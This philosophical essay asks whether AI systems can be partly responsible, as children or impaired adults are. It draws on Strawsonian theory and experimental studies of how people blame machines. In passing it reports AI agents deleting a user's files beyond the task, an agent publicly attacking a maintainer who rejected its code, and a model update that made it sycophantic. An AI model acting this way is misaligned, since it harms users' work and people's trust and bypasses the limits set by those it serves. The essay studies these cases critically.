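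Philosophers disagree about why responsibility and fitting resentment go together. In *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame*, Shoemaker defends a response-dependent theory, on which a person is blameworthy because anger at them is fitting, just as a joke is funny because amusement at it is fitting. On response-independent theories, anger is fitting because the person is already blameworthy, for instance because they did wrong knowingly and voluntarily.

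Shawn Wang attacked response-dependent theories in "Response-Dependence in Moral Responsibility" (2022) with an argument called the Granularity Challenge:

1. Responsibility comes in fine degrees.
2. Facts about which reactive attitudes are appropriate are coarse, and don't reflect small differences between agents.
3. Both claims are true by the same standard of fineness.
4. So facts about reactive attitudes can't fully determine facts about responsibility.

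Wang imagines that Heru and Henry, who both have some mental impairment, steal Ann's passport on different occasions. If we measure competence by the proportion of relevant possible situations in which each man could have acted on moral reasons and left the passport alone, Heru scores 40 percent and Henry 41 percent. Their acts are equally wrong, and Henry is slightly more responsible for his, but Ann won't resent him any more than she resents Heru.

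The first premise is plausible because the capacities that affect responsibility vary by small amounts. Wang supports the second by arguing that human emotions in general are coarse. Someone who wins a $57 prize doesn't feel happier than someone who wins $56. Emotions evolved partly to trigger quick action, and registering every small difference would have been a disadvantage. Even people who describe their emotions unusually precisely tend to use phrases such as "terrible sadness" rather than fine degrees. The third premise is needed because the comparison would prove nothing if we measured responsibility by a stricter standard than we use for resentment.

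Ann could judge that Henry is slightly more responsible, but someone who explains responsibility in terms of fitting resentment can't use that judgement to explain how much resentment is fitting without circularity. It also doesn't help much to imagine a person with a better sense of when to be angry, as a sommelier has a better palate than most diners. Wang replies that the limit comes from human psychology in general, so practice wouldn't remove it.

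Carty rejects the second premise and defends what he calls Strawson's Degree Thesis, the claim that someone is blameworthy for a wrong act to degree D if and only if, and because, they are a fitting target of reactive attitudes to degree D. Each component of an emotion, such as attention, bodily feeling or the impulse to act, can vary. Carty cites research by Dominic Evans and colleagues in which the impulse to escape varied closely with a threat's size and speed and with the distance from safety. He argues that the concern for other people's goodwill in resentment can vary just as finely, as Coren's parents show. How far a parent half-suspends resentment can then determine its intensity.

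This reply only partly succeeds. The research on fear is a good reason to doubt that emotions are as coarse as people's descriptions of them. But the growing child is a weak counterexample, because the differences that parents feel build up over years. Nobody is angrier with a child today because she has matured since yesterday. Wang already accepts that we resent a competent adult more than a young child for the same act. Carty also claims only that small differences sometimes lead to matching differences in feeling, whereas the degree thesis requires a fitting degree of resentment for every degree of blameworthiness.

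A defender of the thesis could appeal to the feelings of many victims rather than Ann's alone. If men like Henry stole passports from a thousand people, a few victims might be noticeably angrier than they would have been with Heru, which would raise the average slightly. The fitting degree of resentment could then depend on this pattern, even though no single victim's anger is so precise. This is a guess about how anger works, but evidence of such a pattern would answer Wang better than the example of the child does.

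On both accounts, responsibility comes in degrees, so the child is partly responsible. The accounts differ in how they explain this.

One could estimate for a program the sort of percentage that Wang assigns to Heru and Henry. Suppose one version of a coding agent refrains from attacking people who reject its code in 990 of 1,000 reruns, and the next version in 991. The difference is too small for anyone to feel. More importantly, it measures only how reliably the agent behaves. In Wang's example, the percentages measure how well each man can take Ann seriously, because we assume that both can do so to some extent. A lift isn't slightly more responsible than another because its doors stop for passengers slightly more often. If resentment toward a program isn't fitting at all, the degree thesis implies that the program isn't blameworthy at all, however competent it is.

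### Blame that helps a child grow up

In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, Victoria McGeer argues that blame has a use beyond responding to what someone did. When a mother is angry with her son for breaking a promise, she also conveys that she hasn't given up on him and thinks he can do better. He may apologise, defend himself, or be indignant in return. Even indignation is a start, because he is treating her complaint as something that needs an answer. If the exchange goes well, they work out what the broken promise meant to her, he makes amends, and she forgives him. He may then understand promises better.

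McGeer calls the ability to take part in such exchanges co-reactivity, and considers it the basic feature of a responsible agent. A co-reactive person cares, or can come to care, about meeting the standards that other people's anger and gratitude express. McGeer compares these attitudes to scaffolding. In *Scaffolding agency* (2019), she argues that responsible agents need this scaffolding to maintain their capacities as well as to develop them, so adults need it too. She calls her account "proleptic", meaning that it involves treating something as already present in order to help bring it about.

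McGeer would even apply this to the murderer Robert Harris. His upbringing may have left his moral capacities badly undeveloped, but she sees that as a reason to hold him responsible, so as to develop what may be "only nascent in him". She adds that this may call for a partial retreat to the objective stance.

McGeer may be confusing a good effect of anger with a reason for it. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi points out that she couldn't take pride in her children's accomplishments in order to raise their self-esteem. She can be proud only because she thinks they have done something well. Similarly, a mother can't resent her son in order to improve him, though she can pretend to resent him.

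McGeer answers with a comparison to friendship. The world is better for having friendships in it, but someone who helped his friends only to make the world better, and not because he cared about them, would be a poor friend. In the same way, the mother is angry because her son broke his promise, and the benefits explain why it is good that people respond to each other this way.

That defends the practice, but McGeer must still explain why anger is fitting toward a boy who isn't yet fully competent. Her account of co-reactivity helps because it requires only that the boy understand, or be able to come to understand, that someone is judging his conduct and expects a response, even if he doesn't fully grasp why promises matter. Most seven-year-olds can do this, unlike babies. So someone who is angry at the boy is responding to an ability he already has, while anticipating others that he will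 develop. This seems right about children but less convincing about Harris, because hoping that he has some undeveloped moral capacity is no evidence that he has it.

Scaffolding may also teach children to act well for the wrong reasons. A boy might keep his promises only because he hates his mother's anger. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) argues that we should accept a gap between our practices of holding people responsible and genuine sensitivity to moral reasons. If someone can count as responsible without that sensitivity, a machine might too.

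### Gogoshin's case for responsible robots

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that a robot would be morally responsible if it could reliably behave according to the moral rules of its society. The argument starts from Strawson's idea that we find out what responsibility is by looking at how people hold each other responsible. Gogoshin thinks these practices mostly deal with behaviour, because we can't see other people's motives and the reasons they give are unreliable. We rarely ask for reasons when someone behaves well, so a man who helps a stranger in order to impress onlookers gets the same praise as one who helps out of kindness.

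Gogoshin argues that our responsibility practices work largely by conditioning. Blame attaches an unpleasant feeling to wrongdoing, which gives people a reason to avoid it whether or not they see why it is wrong. The practices therefore detect and encourage the ability to follow moral norms, but they can't ensure what Gogoshin calls moral autonomy, the ability to act for moral reasons. If human beings can be responsible without moral autonomy, it would be unfair to demand it of robots. And if being responsible is enough for membership in the moral community, a robot that follows moral norms would belong to it.

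Gogoshin leaves it to others to work out whether anyone can build such a robot, though self-driving cars are somewhat encouraging. On this view, a robot programmed to behave well can still be responsible, since we try to program people too. Gogoshin also borrows the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of someone whose character makes them incapable of cruelty, but whom we can still praise for acting kindly.

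The weak point is the move from what we can observe to what we are responding to. In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents him on learning why he didn't come. If he had been taking someone to hospital instead, he would have broken the same promise, but the friend would probably have forgiven him at once. We have to infer motives from behaviour and often get them wrong, but they still affect whether resentment is fitting. A doctor similarly infers an infection from a fever without supposing that the infection is just the fever.

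Gogoshin's standard also gives odd results for people. Under this standard, an adult who consistently breaks moral norms lacks the capacity to follow them reliably, and Gogoshin accepts that such a person is not responsible. A lifelong swindler would then be exempt, while someone who cheated a customer once would be responsible. Some persistent offenders may lack the capacity, but others seem able to follow the norms when the police are watching.

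The argument shows that robots could take part in social cooperation, since a self-driving car that reliably gives way to pedestrians helps everyone use the road safely. But pedestrians also rely on traffic lights for safety, and they don't consider the lights responsible.

Gogoshin concedes that holding a robot to account wouldn't give victims everything they want. Robots can't feel guilt, and victims may find a performance of it unsatisfying. But many people can't give victims this satisfaction either, including some who are struggling with addiction or mental disorder. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of people who can't, and help those they have wronged. The same institutions could help people harmed by robots. This sensible proposal doesn't require the robot to be responsible, and it would offer victims help that Tigard's sanctions don't, since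 those only restrict or alter the machine.

### Training compared with upbringing

Gogoshin points out that upbringing begins with something like conditioning. Parents reward and scold children who are too young to understand why hitting is wrong. Later, they explain more fully, hoping the children will come to care about those reasons for their own sake. Reinforcement learning resembles the early stage, except that scores from people or other programs replace the rewards and scoldings.

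Some training methods also use explanations. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, then trained it on the revisions. This is a little like asking a child to reread an unkind message and think about how to put it better.

But a parent has to influence the child through what the child understands and cares about, even if at first the child cares only about avoiding a scolding. Training alters the model's internal numbers directly, whether or not the model understands the criticism. Even training with explanations differs in this way from the exchanges McGeer describes. The people who score answers also usually have no grievance of their own. Someone who marks down an insulting reply was probably not the target of the insult, so she is more like an examiner than like the brother whose sister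 read his messages.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, offers a closer parallel with upbringing. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. Parents do much the same when they let a twelve-year-old walk to school alone and a sixteen-year-old go away for a weekend.

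People can extend autonomy either after seeing evidence of reliability or before. A bank raises a customer's credit limit after seeing a good record of repayment, and an airline can rely more on an autopilot as it passes more tests, but neither has to see this as raising someone. Parents often go further and trust a child slightly before she has earned it, because being trusted can help her become trustworthy. Only this early trust is proleptic. An AI company that waits for evidence before removing a restriction is acting more like the bank, which seems wise given what Claude did to Baude's lecture notes.

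Treating a model as responsible might still make it behave better. Researchers could test this by telling some copies of a model that they are trusted to look after a set of files, giving other copies the same instructions without the statement of trust, and comparing how many files each group deletes. If the first group deleted fewer, that would be a reason to include the statement in the instructions. It wouldn't show that the model had begun to care about the files' owner, since the words might only make careful behaviour more likely, as a request to check one's work can.

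### What a user's rebuke changes

When Baude complained to Claude, his complaint became part of the text Claude used to produce its next replies. It could therefore change how Claude behaved for the rest of that conversation, but it wouldn't have changed the underlying model. A system with a memory feature might save a note such as "Ask before deleting anything" and use it in later conversations with the same person, but the note wouldn't help other users.

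A rebuke can affect other users if the developer collects it and uses it to train a later model. It is then one small item among a great many, and its effect depends on what the developer chooses to reward. Gogoshin similarly imagines robots that learn from people's negative reactions, so that blame could reform them directly.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The model had learned to please people, as a child may learn to say whatever keeps a parent calm. Gogoshin's worry that approval and disapproval can draw attention away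 from moral reasons seems to apply at least as much to models as to people.

If a user wants to improve later models, a clear report of what went wrong is probably more useful than an angry message. The developer needs to know that Claude deleted files when the user had asked only for new page numbers. But anger itself can teach a child something, because she may not have realised how much the messages mattered to her brother until she saw how upset he was.

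### Uneven abilities and separate lives

A child's moral abilities tend to grow together. As she gets better at explaining why promises matter, she usually also gets better at keeping them, minds more when she lets a friend down, and has more friendships to lose. Many teenagers can argue well about fairness and still behave thoughtlessly, but the abilities develop closely enough together that parents can speak of how mature a child is for her age and let that guide how much they blame her.

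Language models develop very differently from children. A model can discuss the ethics of promising as well as many adults, yet nothing obvious is at stake for it if it breaks a promise. It has no friendship to repair and no reputation among its peers that it evidently minds losing. Calling it half responsible, like a child of a certain age, would suggest that mild resentment is fitting, when perhaps none is. If a model is partly responsible at all, its exemption is more likely to be partial in kind than in degree.

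This unevenness also makes it harder to know when to stop making allowances. Parents can reasonably take a thoughtful apology from a ten-year-old as a sign that she is growing up, because children who can't yet feel sorry are rarely good at explaining what they did wrong. A model's apology isn't such a sign, and better apologies from later models would not show that those models were any closer to being sorry.

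A child also has a single continuing life. If the girl who lost her phone at ten respects her brother's privacy at fifteen, it is partly because of what happened then. Her parents blamed her with that future in mind. By contrast, many copies of a language model run at once, and a rebuke in one conversation doesn't reach the others. If the developer later trains a better model, everyone who uses it benefits, but by then the conversation that Baude complained in may be over and the model he complained to may be out of service.

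Developers sometimes continue training an existing model, which gives the old and new models some physical continuity, so one could reply that the new model is the old one grown up. But a developer can also go back to an earlier version, train it in two different ways and release both, whereas a child grows into only one adult. If only one of the two models learned to be careful with files, it would be hard to say whether the model that deleted Baude's notes had become more careful.

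An agent that keeps lasting notes, such as MJ Rathbun, is a better candidate for something like upbringing. If it had responded to Shambaugh's complaint by adding a rule against personal attacks to its personality file, the complaint would have changed the same agent that deserved it, if any agent did. But its operator could then have deleted the rule, and MJ Rathbun would have had no other record of it.

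## How people in experiments blame machines

Researchers have asked people for more than a decade how much they blame machines. The answers can show whether people already treat machines as partly responsible. Their response is partial in degree if they blame, praise and question a machine less than they would a person. It is partial in kind if they do some of these things as much as they would with a person and others hardly at all.

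### Between a person and a vending machine

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. A researcher in another room secretly controlled it (University of Washington, *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield*, 2012). Each student had two minutes to find objects from a list and would win $20 for finding seven. They all found at least seven, but Robovie told them they had found only five. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

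In interviews afterwards, 65 percent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some extent. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. In most later experiments, people read about harm to a stranger, which can arouse indignation at most. The students in Kahn's experiment had a grievance of their own, so their reactions come closer to resentment.

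An average rating between a person and a vending machine doesn't necessarily mean that individual students held Robovie partly responsible. Thirty-five percent of them didn't hold it accountable at all. If half of a group blames a machine fully and the other half doesn't blame it, the average is halfway between, even though nobody thinks the machine is half responsible.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found signs of such a split. In three studies with 1,153 participants, an AI system either rejected a job applicant or gave an emergency patient low priority. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user each deserved, and explained their ratings. In 417 explanations, people stressed the machine's part in the decision or said outright that it was to blame. These people blamed it about as much as they blamed the developer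 and the user. In another 174, people rejected the idea of blaming a machine, and they gave it almost no blame.

The split is partly built into the categories, since anyone who writes "the system is to blame" will probably give it a high rating. Participants who pointed out that humans had programmed the system fell in between, blaming it about a point less than others did, all else being equal. So some people seem to blame machines partially, but the averages make this look more common than it is.

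### Which excuses people accept

In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), 513 people in the United States each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions rain diluted the fertiliser, and in others many people fell ill.

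Participants' judgments depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on what kind of agent Jarvis was. They thought the action wrong if Jarvis knew and not wrong if Jarvis didn't, whether or not Jarvis was a robot. They therefore accepted "It didn't know" as an excuse for a robot. They were also about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say that the employee did. When they could say instead that the robot merely "had information", they didn't prefer this more cautious wording.

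Excusing a robot implies that it could be blameworthy. These participants may not have meant to concede that, but they applied the same distinction to the robot that they would apply to a neighbour.

Participants still blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill, even though they thought its action was about as wrong. They also tended to blame the robot less when it caused illness than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is responsible. If they are right, the lower blame reflects who else might be at fault, and is little evidence of whether people think robots lack some capacity. The differences between the three agents were also small.

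In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested another plea, that the agent was following orders. In their story, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user named Henry Brown. In one version he tells it to hack them. In another he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses the method. They later reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100. Just over 50 people read each version in which the AI did the hacking, and about 80 read each reversed version.

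| Who did the hacking | Blame if told to hack | Blame if told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

An order to hack lowered blame for the AI by about 27 points, but blame for the human by only about 7. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to disobey instructions, and an AI as controlled by whoever instructs it. Many participants apparently assumed that the AI couldn't refuse, and so gave it something like an exemption limited to acts it was instructed to perform.

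When the AI chose the method itself, people still blamed it 20 points less than a human who did the same. That looks like partial blame in degree. But in a further version the AI also chose its own goal, having inferred that money would increase its influence over society, and blame stayed at 73. If people matched blame to autonomy by degrees, it should have risen. (The comparison between humans and AI is also rough, because it comes from separately recruited groups, and a person who robs a bank on an AI's orders is an odd character.)

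### Blame without outrage

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about several forms of responsibility, including answerability, which they took from Shoemaker. They ran two experiments with about 200 people each, using real Florida cases in which a court had to decide whether to grant bail. Each participant read four cases involving a human and four involving an AI program. In one experiment the human or program advised a judge, and in the other it made the decision. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as that the human or program should justify its advice, or should be blamed for violating the defendant's rights.

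Participants rated humans higher than AI programs on whether they had the task, authority and skills to protect defendants or prevent crimes, and a duty to see that this happened. But they rated the two about equally on blame and on whether they should compensate victims. They agreed most strongly that both should justify themselves. AI advisers scored slightly lower on this than human advisers, but AI decision-makers scored no lower than human ones. Human decision-makers received clearly more praise than AI ones, though there was no such difference between advisers.

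Participants didn't rate the AI lower on every question, which suggests partiality in kind. But their answers don't divide where Shoemaker's theory would predict. They blamed the AI as much as a human even though they thought it had less of a duty to prevent the harm, which is odd because people usually deserve blame for failing in a duty. Participants also thought that AI and humans had caused the outcome to a similar extent, and Lima and colleagues suggest that blame begins with a judgement about who caused it. If so, much of this blame may be like blaming a carpenter for a warped table, which requires no resentment. The demand for justification is also ambiguous, because someone who says a program should justify its decisions may be making a demand of the court that uses it.

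Outrage is closer to what Strawson meant by indignation than a blame rating is. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, with more than 3,900 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, which Bigman and colleagues attribute to the belief that machines have no prejudiced motive. People were more outraged at an algorithm if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it. Strawson would expect both results, because on his account indignation responds to ill will, and in the second case people could attribute ill will to the programmers.

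Lima and colleagues found something similar in 2023. Participants who read that the AI had rejected the applicant because she was a woman blamed the developer and the user more than other participants did, but they blamed the AI about as much. Most people would resent a human recruiter who gave that reason, because it would reveal an attitude toward women. If participants had resented the AI, its stated reason should have affected how much they blamed it. Blame for the AI did depend slightly on whether the decision led to a patient's death, which again suggests that people were responding to an outcome.

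The results in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) conflict with this account. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. It is unclear why the results differ. People may not have a settled view of whether algorithms have motives, so small changes in a story could change their answers.

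On balance, people's reactions to machines seem partial more because some kinds of reaction are missing than because all of them are weaker. People readily say that a machine did wrong, is to blame for the result and should explain itself, but they often show less outrage and pay little attention to whether its reasons were malicious. However, this evidence comes from different experiments with different machines, and "blame" could mean several things to participants. A more convincing experiment would ask the same people, about the same machine, whether they felt angry at it, thought badly of its character, disapproved of its judgement and wanted an apology.

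### The missing comparison with children

There seems to be no experiment that compares how people blame an AI with how they blame a child or an impaired adult for the same act, even though philosophers often make this comparison. Carro and Lagnado mention minors as a possible subject for future research because minors also have limited autonomy.

Two studies come close to testing whether people make the same allowances for a child and a robot. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, compared judgements about a boy and a humanoid robot in three studies of children (415 participants) and one of adults (156). Participants judged moral standing, meaning whether it matters morally how someone treats the boy or the robot, rather than blame. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes an internet survey in which 2,399 people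 compared pairs of characters, who included a five-year-old girl, a man in a persistent vegetative state and a robot. They thought that characters with more agency, such as adults, deserved more punishment for a misdeed. But a general question about punishment can't show whether people make the same allowances for the girl and the robot.

A better experiment would describe a ten-year-old, an adult with a mild intellectual disability and an AI agent who each delete someone's files after being told not to. If people make allowances for the AI as they do for the child, they should be somewhat less angry at both than at an ordinary adult, and should want both to be sorry. If they criticise the AI's judgement as readily as an adult's but see no point in it being sorry, they are treating it quite differently from the child.

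### Whether the humans escape

Many people worry that blaming a machine lets its makers and users off. *Time* drew this conclusion from the Robovie experiment, warning that if robots are to blame then essentially nobody is. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an institution can hide behind the claim that "the algorithm made the decision". Their main example is a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny patients care that their doctors had approved. But UnitedHealth, which denies wrongdoing, does not blame the algorithm. Killoran and Park report its defence as being that human reviewers made every decision and the algorithm was only a guide.

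Killoran and Park think AI can't be responsible, but they don't want people to stop blaming it, because complaints about AI can reveal what humans did wrong. A patient who says "I couldn't change what it decided", for instance, may be pointing to a lack of human oversight. This is sensible, but the complaint helps only if someone traces it to the people who could have provided that oversight.

The evidence on whether blame moves from humans to machines is mixed. In 2023 Lima and colleagues found that people who stressed the AI's role in a decision blamed its developer about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale. Participants also blamed developers and users heavily in every scenario. These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming the machine more means blaming humans less.

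This result doesn't rule out all shifting of blame, because some people are harsher than others and would blame both the machine and its developer more, which could hide a shift. In the same studies, participants who stressed the AI's programming blamed the AI less and the developer about half a point more. Carro and Lagnado also cite experiments by Minjoo Joo that support the worry that blaming an AI shifts blame away from humans. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) reports Joo's finding that people blame an AI more if they think it has a humanlike mind. Carro and Lagnado add that these people then held the human less accountable.

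In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed a user less when the story changed in ways unrelated to what he did. When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, they blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Another experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. He had made the same request in both versions, so a company or user might escape some blame by describing the machine in more detail.

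Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by its algorithm than for discrimination by a human. People may excuse the company just because no one seems to have meant any harm, without blaming the algorithm instead.

### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

In court, jurors may have to divide 100 percent of the fault among the parties. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't take a share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the fault they would have given it. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. They then learned that the AI couldn't bear fault and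 divided all of the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault in the data-loss case because it had deleted files "without checking with anyone first". The same juror saw no reason to blame the company separately, which is how critics fear companies will escape blame. Another juror, in the second round, assigned the AI's share of the fault to its maker, writing, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

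Three jurors in the manuscript case began with the same division and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. The second divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, so each share grew a little. The third gave more to the victim and the user, and the company ended up with less fault than before.

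Nguyen and colleagues use "leakage" to mean that the AI's share of the fault goes to the victim or the user. If the company should take the whole share, leakage occurred in 73 percent of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. If the others' shares only need to stay in proportion, it occurred in 27 percent of the 95 verdicts for which they could calculate this. The lower figure is better evidence that companies benefit, because the higher one counts the second juror's answer as leakage even though that juror didn't favour the company over anyone else. Even the lower figure may be partly noise, since people who divide fault twice may change their minds anyway, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided it twice with the AI still included.

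These results are compatible with those of Lima and colleagues. Someone can be angry at an AI's developer without being any less angry at its user, but a juror who gives the AI 15 percent of the fault has only 85 percent left for everyone else. So blaming a machine is probably more dangerous where people have to divide fault than where they only express what they feel. Leaving the machine off the list of parties at fault doesn't remove the danger, because jurors may assign some of its share to the victim, who then receives less compensation.

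Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a company and a user are both careless with AI, they should be jointly liable, so that the victim could recover the full amount they owe from either one. This would help if the AI's share had been assigned to a user who couldn't pay, but not if it had been assigned to the victim.

### What people do and what is fitting

These findings don't show whether blaming a machine is fitting. Stuart and Kneer say this about their own results, and add that mistaken blame could still become morally and legally important if it became common.

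The experiments still matter to followers of Strawson, because he began from how people respond to one another and which pleas they accept. Researchers can test a philosopher's claim that "we" don't really blame machines, and Kahn's students seem to be counterexamples.

Strawson thought resentment too deeply rooted for a belief in determinism to remove it. Blame for machines seems much less deeply rooted. Nearly two-thirds of the mock jurors never assigned the AI any fault, and many of Lima's participants dismissed the whole idea. They were judging harm to strangers, and someone who had lost a year's work might find it harder to be detached. But if most people can easily adopt or drop their blame for machines, an argument about whether it is fitting could change what they do.

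## Whether a machine belongs among marginal agents at all

Anyone who compares an AI system to a child, a psychopath or a person with dementia treats it as a being that falls short of full responsibility. Some philosophers reject this starting point because they think machines don't belong among responsible agents, even as marginal cases. Others object on behalf of the people AI is compared to, who have often had to fight for a place in the moral community.

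### Belonging by default

Suppose a man on a train shouts at you, and his daughter explains that he has advanced dementia. You had assumed that he was a party to ordinary human relationships, and her explanation removes that assumption, at least in part. Strawson's exemptions all work this way. But we have no reason to make the same assumption about a coding agent, so a plea would have nothing to remove, and on this argument the concept of exemption does not apply to machines.

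Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, makes the argument more exact by asking whether a robot that does what a human does has the same moral reasons for doing it. Some reasons depend on who you are. If a seven-year-old is dangerously overweight, his mother has a reason to make him lose weight that his doctor lacks. Ho thinks being human gives everyone a weaker reason of this sort toward everyone else, and calls it a human-relative reason. In one example, Jane falls on some stairs and a stranger, Charlie, walks past without a word. He may have no duty to help, since she can get up by herself. But they are already in a human relationship, so he has a reason to show concern and she has a reason to resent him. A robot that passed her would show no ill will or indifference, because it has no will.

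Ho also uses a scene from the film *I, Robot*. A robot can save only one of two drowning people. It saves the detective Spooner, whose chance of survival is 45 percent, instead of a girl whose chance is 11 percent, even though he keeps telling it to save her. If a person had done this, Spooner could have resented being ignored, the rescuer could have apologised, and he could have forgiven them. None of this is possible with the robot, which makes the experience worse for him.

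The argument also applies when a machine blames a person. Following Scanlon, Ho says you have no business blaming people unless their conduct impairs their relationship with you. A shopper can complain about a couple shouting in a mall because the couple are disrespecting her, but a robot on an errand for its owner can't, because nobody has disrespected it. On this view, MJ Rathbun would have been meddling when it blamed Shambaugh, even if he had been prejudiced.

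But Ho stipulates that the robots have no emotions, consciousness or personhood, and says that the argument doesn't cover robots that are persons. So the robot's lack of a will seems enough to explain why Jane can't resent it, without adding that it isn't human. Aliens help to separate the two explanations. An alien who landed tomorrow would never have been a party to human relationships, but if it understood us, cared about how we treated it and lied to us anyway, resentment would seem fitting. If so, we can resent someone who has never taken part in human relationships.

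Ho considers the reply that people can choose to form relationships with robots, as they do with pets. Ho answers that dogs have emotions and can be loyal, so we may have reason to be grateful to them. Choosing a relationship with a robot is more like adopting a child, where the reasons to look after each other begin only with the adoption, whereas human beings have reasons toward each other from the start. This difference concerns only how the relationship begins, since we don't think parents owe a daughter less because she is adopted. But a couple can't adopt a lamp, because choice creates a relationship only with something that has the right capacities.

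*Artificial Persons* (2026) takes this reply further, arguing that an AI with no feelings could still have the two moral powers that the philosopher John Rawls attributed to persons, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A critic might object that a conception of the good includes attachments and loyalties, which an unfeeling machine lacks. *Artificial Persons* answers that it would be enough for the machine to count other people's well-being as valuable for its own sake. This may be enough for working out fair terms of cooperation, but it is less convincing as an account of what a resentful person wants. The colleague who read your letters aloud and then said "Noted" might sincerely think your well-being worth promoting, and you would still feel that he had missed the point.

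The membership argument also relies on Strawson's account of the participant attitude, which philosophers widely regard as incomplete at best, as Beglin (2024) notes in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*. Until someone explains what participants have in common, saying that machines aren't participants asserts the conclusion with little support. Still, the argument does show that the burden of proof differs. We should assume that a stranger is responsible until we learn otherwise, but we need positive evidence before we consider a machine responsible.

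### Who draws the boundary

It matters who decides which beings are participants. Strawson often wrote as though the other person's condition leads us to take the objective stance. *The objective stance and the boundary problem* (Bagnoli, 2021) argues that taking this stance is something we do to people and must justify. The justification may concern the other person's capacities, as with the man on the train, or our own interests. A woman may come to see an abusive partner as a creature of uncontrollable rage because this hurts less than remaining his victim. A government may treat migrants crossing the Mediterranean as a security problem because this is convenient.

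Bagnoli thinks the stance always takes something away from the other person, even when there are good grounds for it, though she doesn't think it is always wrong. It is unilateral, and it makes the other person an outsider whose complaints have less force, because insiders decide whose complaints count. She concludes that the boundary of the moral community is open to challenge. Outsiders can challenge it by claiming responsibility for their actions and resenting their exclusion, since this claims the right to speak with moral authority.

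Bagnoli writes only about people, but the dispute at matplotlib looks a little like the ones she describes. The maintainers adopted their rule against unsupervised agents to save their own time, and they could do so without settling what the agents were capable of. MJ Rathbun then protested as an outsider would, by accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

When a patient protests at being talked about as though she weren't in the room, her protest is evidence that she has the capacities the doctors are overlooking. A language model's protest, like its apologies, is much weaker evidence, because the model can write one whether or not it minds being excluded. We still shouldn't ignore such protests on principle, because then nothing a machine wrote could ever count in its favour. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related objection about moral standing, that no current or near-future AI system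 can satisfy an ethical framework that demands proof of an inner life. It would be better to look for evidence besides the protest, such as whether the agent would give up something else it pursues to gain the standing it asks for.

Bagnoli's argument also helps explain why the burden of proof should differ for machines. She holds that we wrong a person if we take the objective stance toward them without good reason, because people depend on relationships and lose something when others withdraw. Mistakenly excluding a machine would wrong it only if it had something similar to lose, and at present we have little evidence that any machine does.

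### Tigard and Champagne on what comes first

Tigard's case for holding machines responsible also depends on who decides which agents count as responsible. In the article that proposed sanctions for machines, he described two views of responsibility. On one, people are responsible because a community holds them responsible. On the other, responsibility is a property people already have, which a community tries to detect. He wanted to avoid both extremes.

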